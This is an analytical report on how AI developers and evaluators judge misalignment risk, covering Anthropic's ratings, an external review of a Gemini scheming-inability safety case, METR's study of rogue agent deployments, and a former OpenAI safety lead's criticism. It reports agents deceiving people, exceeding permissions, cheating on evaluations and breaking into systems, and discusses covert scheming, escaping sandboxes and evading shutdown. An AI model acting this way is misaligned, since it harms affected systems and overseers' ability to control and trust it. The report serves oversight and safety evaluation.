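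Anthropic's confidence varies by claim. For Opus 4, it said it was "reasonably confident" in the overall assessment but only "moderately confident" that the model lacked consistent dangerous goals. For Mythos Preview, it says it does not believe the model has such goals. It also says that its experiments on models it deliberately trained to be misaligned are less informative about Mythos Preview, because those models were much less capable. Three days after publishing the report, it narrowed a hopeful statement about future risk to cover only failures like those it had already seen in Mythos Preview.

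When Anthropic raised its rating to "low" in August, readers couldn't tell from the word alone whether the company had seen worse behaviour, given its models more freedom or lost confidence in its tests. The April report suggests that greater ability and more independent use can raise the rating even when alignment results improve. Anthropic had also discovered the break-ins by its own models in July, which is an obvious possible reason for the change. Attaching even rough numbers to the ratings would at least show how far the estimate had moved.

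### The case that Gemini could not scheme

Google DeepMind used the argument from inability that Bowman found doubtful. In 2025 its researchers published a safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro, arguing that the model could not cause severe harm by covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. They claimed that a misaligned model would need both stealth at the level of the best humans and at least basic situational awareness to do so. They tested the model for both and concluded that it did not meet these requirements. The argument is attractive because it does not require establishing the model's aims.

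*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes how six outside reviewers spent about a day a week for three months examining the safety case. They set out to show that the model was unsafe to deploy, because a developer naturally looks for reasons to think it is safe.

They first disputed the idea that severe harm requires exceptional stealth. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In 2012, a bad software change at the trading firm Knight Capital sent over four million orders to the market in 45 minutes, costing the firm more than $460 million. In both cases, a single change with enough access got past ordinary controls without anyone hiding it.

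CrowdStrike is the better example because Knight Capital lost less than $1 billion, one of the thresholds Barrett and colleagues use to define severe harm. Google DeepMind could reply that both cases were accidents, while its argument was about scheming. But a misaligned model could make the same kind of change on purpose, and it would need little stealth if the change looked like an ordinary mistake.

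The reviewers then assessed how strongly the test results supported the conclusion by considering whether those results would be more likely if it were true than if it were false. A test's detection rate matters for the same reason. They judged the results moderate evidence that Gemini did poorly on the tasks Google DeepMind had designed, but only weak evidence that it lacked the same abilities in real use. Google DeepMind had not shown that the model was performing as well as it could, and the tests of situational awareness covered a narrow range of tasks.

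Barrett and colleagues could not tell whether the case was meant to support the deployment of Gemini 2.5 Pro or was only research. They also could not tell whether "internal deployment" meant a few research teams or the whole of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and controls Android, Chrome and Search. They point out that customers want models that understand their situation, so Google DeepMind is working to add some of the abilities whose absence made the model safe.

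The reviewers had little contact with Google DeepMind, so the company may have had some of the missing analysis but not published it. They praise the case for being unusually explicit and call its gaps typical of the field. They could find these gaps only because Google DeepMind wrote out its reasoning step by step.

### METR inside four companies

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR, an outside organisation, far more access for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Each provided its most capable internal models with their raw chains of thought, and shared confidential information on how it used and monitored AI. METR assessed the companies and their internal agents rather than a particular product.

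METR asked whether agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without people's knowledge or permission. It sorted the evidence into means, motive and opportunity, and concluded that agents in February and March 2026 plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to make one highly robust. METR judged that they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation by the company, or kept it running against a determined effort to shut it down. It expected this limit to weaken considerably within months.

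That is less comforting than "very low" but easier to interpret, because it describes what could and could not happen. Like "very low", it does not give a probability.

When assessing agents' motives, METR gave little weight to propensity tests or staged demonstrations of misalignment, according to its *Progress Report* (2026). It relied more on real incidents, cheating in its own evaluations and information about what training rewards. Agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded their permissions to finish or appear to finish. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent took egregious action to gain long-term power. The agents that attacked Hugging Face four months later fit this pattern fairly well, since they were mostly trying to beat a test.

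METR discloses several limits on its independence. Any company could have withdrawn during the process without the public knowing. Companies could redact or anonymise confidential information about themselves, and METR mentioned this only where it thought the omission mattered a lot for its conclusions. It challenged redactions only when it had a relatively strong reason. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and it avoided inviting comparisons between companies.

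However, no company had the right to approve the final report, although some of METR's earlier agreements had given companies that right. METR stands by its conclusions but acknowledges that it depends on good relations with the companies it assesses. A critic would probably consider the missing comparisons the biggest loss, because readers can't tell whether one company is much safer than the other three. METR tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026.

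### What each conclusion rests on

Some verdicts come from a rate or score, some from tests of ability, and others from an argument or an expert's judgement of mixed evidence. The last row uses OpenAI's comparison of GPT-6.2 with GPT-6 Astra.

| Source and subject | Conclusion | Main support |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic on Opus 4 | It is unreliable on long, complex tasks | Capability results and everyday use |
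| Anthropic on Opus 4 | It can't reliably hide complex sabotage | Capability results |
| Anthropic on Opus 4 | It is unlikely to have lasting dangerous goals | Expert judgement of audits and monitoring |
| Anthropic on Mythos Preview | Its training tasks are unlikely to reward power-seeking | Scores for the tasks, with manual review |
| Anthropic on Mythos Preview | Overall risk is very low, but higher than before | An argument combining two judgements |
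| Google DeepMind on Gemini 2.5 Pro | It lacks the abilities it would need to scheme | Capability results |
| Google DeepMind on Gemini 2.5 Pro | Scheming can't cause severe harm without those abilities | An argument |
| METR on four companies | Agents could start a small rogue deployment, but not a highly robust one | Expert judgement of tests, incidents and company information |
| OpenAI on GPT-6.2 | It does about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests | Rates |

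The rates and scores support comparatively narrow conclusions. None of the broad verdicts on misalignment comes from a formula with numbers in it.

Those verdicts also don't depend on evidence about misuse, because Anthropic explicitly excludes intentional misuse from its account of how Mythos Preview could cause harm. The argument doesn't use the block rates the company publishes. These reports therefore don't fit well with the critics' claim that a company's overall safety claim relies on the part it has measured. Their better complaint is that the conclusion depends heavily on judgement.

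### Why safety engineers want an argument

Engineers who work on aircraft and nuclear plants might see a bigger problem than the lack of a single number. In their view, a safety case has to explain why the evidence supports the claim, and a good test result can't do that by itself. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) criticise a published example of an AI safety case in which the developer would move from test evidence to the claim that a system poses no risk of new cyberattacks, without an argument connecting them.

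Feakins and colleagues also object that AI researchers usually start a safety case too late, once the model is finished, and conclude that it is safe because testers couldn't find a serious fault. British nuclear regulators introduced safety cases in 1965, and engineers now maintain them from the start of a system's development until it goes out of use. An aircraft engine is safe to fly because people made careful decisions throughout its design, and firing birds at it is one of many checks.

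By this standard, Anthropic's examination of its training tasks for Mythos Preview improves on the Opus 4 report because it covers how the company made the model, but it is still far from what an aviation regulator would expect. Barrett and colleagues make a similar demand of Google DeepMind. They argue that in safety-critical industries, testing the product is never enough without evidence about the organisation and its processes.

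The engineers' view also applies to misuse. A block rate, however precise, supports a safety claim only if there is also a good argument about what the test left out.

Developers write their own safety arguments, and they have money and reputation at stake. They may also overlook problems in good faith because they expect to find the model safe. Feakins and colleagues acknowledge the danger of "paper safety", when a safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise that confirms a decision someone has already made. They also discuss the researcher Greenblatt's criticism that safety cases have bad effects on how developers think, and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. They reply that developers preparing a proper safety case do concentrate on collecting evidence, from the beginning of development.

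This answer works only if companies follow the proper method. Feakins and colleagues describe how safety cases should work, but a company that wants a reassuring document can copy the format without the rigour. Numerical results don't remove the incentive to reassure, since the company also chooses the test, but they can be repeated. An outsider with access can rerun an attack on a filter and see whether the result changes, which isn't possible with Anthropic's judgement that several pieces of incomplete evidence together show the risk is very low.

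Outsiders can challenge a company's published argument without inside access. Barrett and colleagues found the CrowdStrike example without seeing Gemini's internals, because one counterexample can break a general claim. It therefore makes sense to demand that companies publish reasoning outsiders can criticise and give independent reviewers enough access to check the facts behind it. METR has had considerable access, while Barrett's team could criticise the company without depending on a continuing relationship with it. A regulator might combine access and independence to a degree that neither group did.

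### Robinson's criticism from inside OpenAI

David Robinson led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, including the one on GPT-6 Astra, until he resigned in the autumn of 2026. He oversaw reports on 12 major launches and led the drafting of the company's current Preparedness Framework. In an essay for *The Atlantic*, which thezvi quotes at length, he wrote that as far as he knew, he had never met a colleague at OpenAI who had experience keeping planes or nuclear reactors safe.

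Robinson criticises the organisation behind the reports. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* quotes his argument that OpenAI and its rivals build and release advanced AI with "far less redundancy and rigor" than the nuclear industry applies. In an interview published as WBOI's *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture* (2026), he gives the example of a tired aircraft mechanic who ticks the wrong box, a mistake that other safeguards keep from causing a disaster. His essay also cites the failure of OpenAI's kill switch in September.

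The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* reports OpenAI's reply that it makes sure its models don't become more capable than it can safely manage, and that it pauses training or holds back models when necessary. Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’* reports that OpenAI also pointed to its work with outside evaluators and better real-time monitoring. The pauses in 2026 and the shelved release of GPT-6.1 Astra support the first part of that reply. But Joshua Achiam of OpenAI called the core of Robinson's criticism "substantial and correct" and said that practices suitable for the models of 2025 were no longer enough.

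Robinson worries about near-term attacks on power, water and military systems, whether a person or a model starts them, and most of all about a later loss of control. He thinks better engineering would help with much of this, but he sees alignment as a scientific problem that nobody knows how to solve, so hiring people from aviation would not be enough. thezvi agrees and argues that even the safety culture Robinson wants would be inadequate for systems much more capable than today's. Robinson does not claim that OpenAI neglects misalignment because it is hard to measure.

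Robinson expects that a model may eventually be better at escaping its sandbox than people are at keeping it in. Developers would then have to rely on the model wanting to do the right thing. In Anthropic's formula, the chance that an attempt succeeds would be close to one, so the risk would be roughly the chance that the model tries.
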